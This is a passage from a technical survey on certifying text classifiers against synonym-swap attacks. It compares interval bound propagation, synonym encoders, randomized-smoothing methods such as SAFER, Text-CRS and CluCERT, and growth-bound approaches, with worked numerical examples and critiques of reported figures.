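IBP does better on all three CNNs, by 5 to 12 points. SEM does better on five of the six recurrent networks, by up to 19 points. On the sixth, the bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, IBP leads by less than a point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 200 test texts. IBP was particularly hard to train on Yahoo! Answers, where the LSTM's clean accuracy was 20 points lower than with ordinary training. These comparisons also leave out IBP's main advantage, which is that it can prove a particular review is safe. The SEM figures show only that three searches failed to find a harmful swap.

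On the IMDB CNN, two papers found IBP more accurate than SEM under PWWS, but by very different margins. In the SEM paper, IBP has 72.5% accuracy under PWWS and SEM has 71.1%, while their clean accuracies are 78.6% and 86.8%. In the table that Bouri and Saoud published in 2025, IBP has 75.9% under PWWS and SEM has 62.2%, and IBP's clean accuracy is 81.7%.

The choice between them depends on how many texts a designer expects attackers to alter. If the share is p, IBP is right more often when its lead under attack, multiplied by p, exceeds SEM's lead on unaltered texts, multiplied by 1 − p. With the 2025 figures, this requires

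13.7p > 5.9(1 − p), or p > 30%.

With the SEM paper's figures, it requires 1.4p > 8.2(1 − p), or p > 85%. A spam filter might face that many altered texts, but a film-review classifier probably doesn't. The 2025 figures are likely more reliable, given the doubts about SEM's original results.

Adversarial training provides no certificate, and its results depend on how many attacked examples the network sees. When Wang and colleagues added altered versions of 10% of the training texts, the IMDB CNN had 5.3% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 4.4% for the ordinary network. BERT's accuracy rose more, from 40.7% to 52.2%. Huang and colleagues instead attacked the network at every step of training. On short film-review sentences with few synonyms per word, exhaustive checks then gave 74.6% robust accuracy, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training and 76.5% for IBP. Clean accuracy was about three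 points higher with adversarial training than with IBP. For short texts and small synonym lists, adversarial training followed by an exhaustive check may be enough.

### Certificates from random sampling

SAFER's vote over random copies of a text is a form of randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into one that is easier to certify. If an attacker changes a few words, many of the random variants stay the same, so the votes can shift only by a limited amount. A large enough lead for the winning category therefore proves that the attacker's changes can't alter the answer.

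In SAFER, two words count as synonyms if their counter-fitted GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. SAFER draws its random replacements for a word from a larger sampling set, which contains the 100 most similar words in the same component of the synonym graph, or the whole component if it has fewer than 100. For each word, q is the share of its sampling set that also appears in a synonym's sampling set, taking the synonym with the least overlap. An attacker who swaps every word can shift a category's share of the votes by at most 1 minus the product of the q values, and the certificate requires a lead of more than twice that. With ten replaceable words and q = 0.99 for each, the shift is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 points, so the lead must exceed 19 points. With q = 0.9, the limit rises to 65 points, so no lead is large enough. In components of 100 words or fewer, all words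 have the same sampling set and q is 1, so synonym swaps leave the vote shares unchanged, just as swaps within a cluster leave an encoder's output unchanged.

Because SAFER can only estimate the votes, Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 variants per text and accept a 1% chance of a wrong certificate. For a task with two categories, this adds almost 5 points to the required lead. On IMDB, a CNN with SAFER reached 81.2% certified accuracy, compared with 79.7% for IBP under the same synonym lists. BERT with SAFER reached 87.4%. Certified accuracy depends heavily on the size of the sampling sets. With 20 words per set, the CNN's clean accuracy was 88.5%, but its certified accuracy was only 65.6% because the sets overlapped too little. With 1,000 words, certified accuracy was 65.1% because the more distant words lowered clean accuracy.

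*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the word vectors instead of drawing whole words from a set. For synonym swaps, the noise follows a staircase-shaped distribution, which makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones, whereas SAFER treats all words in a set alike. The certificate is a radius, and the classifier's answer stays the same as long as the swaps move the vectors by less than that total distance. Zhang and colleagues convert the radius into a number of words so that it describes an attack on real text. Unlike a synonym encoder, Text-CRS also certifies against attackers who reorder, insert or delete words, using a different kind of noise for each. Averaged over five attacks, they report a certified accuracy of about 82% on news stories and on film and product reviews, with LSTM and BERT.

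CluCERT, from the Wang and colleagues behind the airline example, limits how many words the attacker may change but not which words replace them. It uses a language model to pick out the most important words in the input, which leaves a shorter text of n words. It then keeps s of these at random, replaces the others with similar words, and repeats this many times. It discards variants whose meaning seems to differ from the majority by clustering the sampled sentences, so its clusters have nothing to do with groups of synonyms. The classifier, which can be a large language model, votes on the variants that are left. The certificate covers d changed words if the lead exceeds 2γΔ, where

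Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

is the chance that at least one changed word is among the s that stay, and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With n = 20, s = 2 and γ = 1, five changed words require a lead of 89 points, and six would require more than 100, so five is the limit. Keeping more words makes things worse. With s = 12, even one changed word gives Δ = 0.6, and no text can pass.

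The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how well the replacement step preserves meaning. A smaller γ makes every certificate easier to obtain, and γ = 0 would falsely imply that changing words never affects the votes, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the value of γ. The basic argument also assumes that hidden words have no influence on the sampled text, but in the paper's example CluCERT replaces each hidden word with a similar one. If the attacker changes a hidden word, its replacement can change too, so the bound may fail even with γ = 1. Discarding the less typical variants raises the lead further, but the theorem concerns the votes before any are discarded. CluCERT's certificates should therefore count as weaker evidence than those of IBP or SAFER, even though it is the only one of these methods designed for large language models.

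### A comparison of the certificates

| | Synonym encoder | IBP | SAFER | Text-CRS | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | Same answer under all allowed swaps | Correct answer under all allowed swaps, or up to δ of them | Same majority vote under all allowed swaps | Same vote within a radius, including for reordered, inserted or deleted words | Same vote if at most d words change |
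| Which texts it can certify | Those without boundary words, or with few enough encodings to check | Those whose range stays on the correct side | Those with a large enough lead | Those with a large enough lead | Those with a large enough lead, after shortening |
| How exact it is | Exact if the check is complete | Never wrong, but rejects some safe texts | 1% chance of error, and rejects some safe texts | Small chance of error, and rejects some safe texts | Depends on γ |
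| Models | Any that always gives the same answer to the same text | Shallow CNNs, recurrent and simple attention networks | Any | Any | Any, including large language models |
| Cost | One run per reachable encoding | About two runs per text, but slower training | 5,000 runs per text | Many runs per text | Many runs, plus a language model to shorten the text |
| Use of the synonym list | Clusters come from the list, and gaps appear when the attacker uses another | The list defines the boxes | The list defines the swaps and the sampling sets | Distances between vectors replace the list | The list only supplies random replacements |

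The rows about exactness and models show a tradeoff. IBP gives a firm proof but only for small networks. The sampling methods work with any network but have to run it thousands of times for each text, which is practical for a CNN but takes a lot of compute for a large language model. A synonym encoder avoids both drawbacks on texts without boundary words, but loses the distinctions between merged words.

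Certified accuracies from different papers are not comparable, because each paper defines its own list of allowed swaps. For a CNN with IBP on IMDB, Jia and colleagues report 74.2%, while Ye and colleagues measured 79.7% with their own synonym lists. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.5% on IMDB for its method, CISS, which beat the next-best method by 7.2%. SAFER was among the methods compared, so it scored about 71% at most, while its developers report 87.4%. A designer choosing between these methods would have to run them all on the same lists.

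The large components of the synonym graph also cause problems for SAFER. In one of the same paper's comparisons, SAFER gained some robustness only when its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

### Growth bounds and the word "certified"

Bouri and Saoud take another approach, which limits how fast a network's output can change. Their Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) has an entry Mᵢⱼ for each output i and input coordinate j, which is at least as large as the slope of that output with respect to that coordinate, anywhere in the input space. If a swap moves coordinate j by δⱼ, the output Fᵢ can change by at most

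Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

Training adds the sum of M's entries to the usual loss, which pushes the network toward smaller slopes. Bouri and Saoud work out M for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a newer kind of sequence model.

This inequality could lead to a certificate. The designer would add up the possible changes over all the words the attacker can swap, carry them through to the final scores, and check that the total is smaller than the correct category's lead. For an LSTM, the matrix covers the processing of only one word, so the bound would have to pass through the whole review and would probably get looser at each step, as it does with IBP. The paper's "certified robust accuracy" is actually accuracy under attack, so its 84.3% on IMDB can't be compared with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified.

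Bouri and colleagues (2026) add a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slopes themselves change. Their Smooth Growth Bound Tensor (S-GBT) has an entry Tᵢⱼₖ for each output and pair of input coordinates, and their bound on the change in Fᵢ is

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

The S-GBT bound is never tighter than the GBM bound, although the S-GBT paper describes it as giving tighter certified robustness. S-GBT adds a second sum, which can't be negative, to the GBM bound, which already holds on its own. For tanh, the slope is at most 1 and the curvature at most 0.77, so when the input changes by 0.5, GBM limits the change in the output to 0.5 and S-GBT limits it to 0.60.

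Curvature would help if the first term used the slope at the actual text instead of the largest slope anywhere. At an input of 2, the slope of tanh is only 0.07, so the limit would be 0.07 × 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.13. Penalizing curvature during training may still make a network harder to attack, but that has to be tested by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the inequality.

The headline result for S-GBT is 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, for a network with a clean accuracy of 63.3%. This again covers only texts that the network classified correctly beforehand, so of all texts it gets about

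0.907 × 0.633 = 57%

right under attack. Bouri and colleagues report a lead of 23.4% over GBM, which would put GBM at about 67% if they mean percentage points. If they copied the GBM figure from the earlier paper, as they appear to have done with SEM's, it covers all sampled texts, and GBM is ahead by about ten points on equal terms. S-GBT couldn't catch up even with a perfect defense, because a network that is right on 63.3% of unaltered texts can't be right on 67% of them under attack.

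### Encoding first, then bounding what is left

An encoder can also be combined with a bound. The encoder handles every swap inside a cluster exactly, so the bound has to cover only the boundary words. After encoding, a word that isn't a boundary word has a single possible code, so its box is a point. A boundary word gets a box around the vectors of the codes it can reach.

With the clusters {a, b} and {c, d}, the text "b a c" from the four-word chain has four possible encodings, because the first and third words can each have the code a or d, while the middle word always has the code a. Suppose the code a has the value 1 and d the value 0, and the network answers "positive" if the sum of the three values minus 0.5 is above 0. The first and third values lie between 0 and 1 and the middle one is exactly 1, so the score lies between 0.5 and 2.5. IBP certifies the text with two runs of the network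 instead of four. If the network subtracts 1.5 instead of 0.5, the range is −0.5 to 1.5 and the certificate fails. This failure is correct, because the variant "c a c" has the encoding "d a d", which scores −0.5.

Encoding doesn't make every box smaller. On the line where a, b, c and d are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the word b originally has a box from 0 to 2. After encoding, its possible codes are a and d, so the box runs from 0 to 3. The boxes for a and d shrink from a width of 1 to 0, and the box for c grows from 2 to 3. Weighted by how often each word occurs, with b at 20% and c at 10%, the average width falls from

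0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 to 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.9.

The combination helps when boundary words are rare and the codes each one can reach are not too far apart. Sorting the vocabulary by frequency, as SEM does, tends to make boundary words rarer but does not bring their codes closer together. A designer could consider both conditions when choosing the clusters, for example by adding a penalty to RobEn's score for the distance between the codes that one word can reach.

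Enumeration can be combined with IBP. Suppose a review has 40 boundary words with two codes each, which gives too many encodings to list. The designer can list every combination of codes for the ten words that widen the output range most, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and use IBP for the other 30 words in each case. This takes about 2,048 runs, two per case. Each case has narrower ranges than the original problem, so some reviews that IBP alone rejects would pass.

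Sampling could replace IBP for BERT and larger networks, where IBP fails. In SAFER's certificate, every replaceable word multiplies the overlap by its q. With 200 such words at q = 0.99, the product is 0.13, and no lead is large enough to certify the prediction. If an encoder came first and all words with the same code shared a sampling set, only the boundary words would count. With 40 boundary words at the same q, the product would be 0.67, and a lead of 67 points would be enough. This assumes that the sampling sets of different codes overlap as much as those of individual synonyms, which may be optimistic because neighboring clusters can be further apart than neighboring words.

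Nobody appears to have tested any of these combinations on synonyms. RobEn came closest, but it used enumeration without bounds, and only against typos. Wang and colleagues trained both SEM and IBP networks, but only to compare them with each other. A first test could train a CNN with IBP on text encoded with SEM's clusters and compare its certified accuracy on IMDB with that of IBP alone, using the same synonym lists for both. Merging words would also lower the combined network's clean accuracy somewhat, so the encoder would be worthwhile only if it raised certified accuracy by more than that loss.
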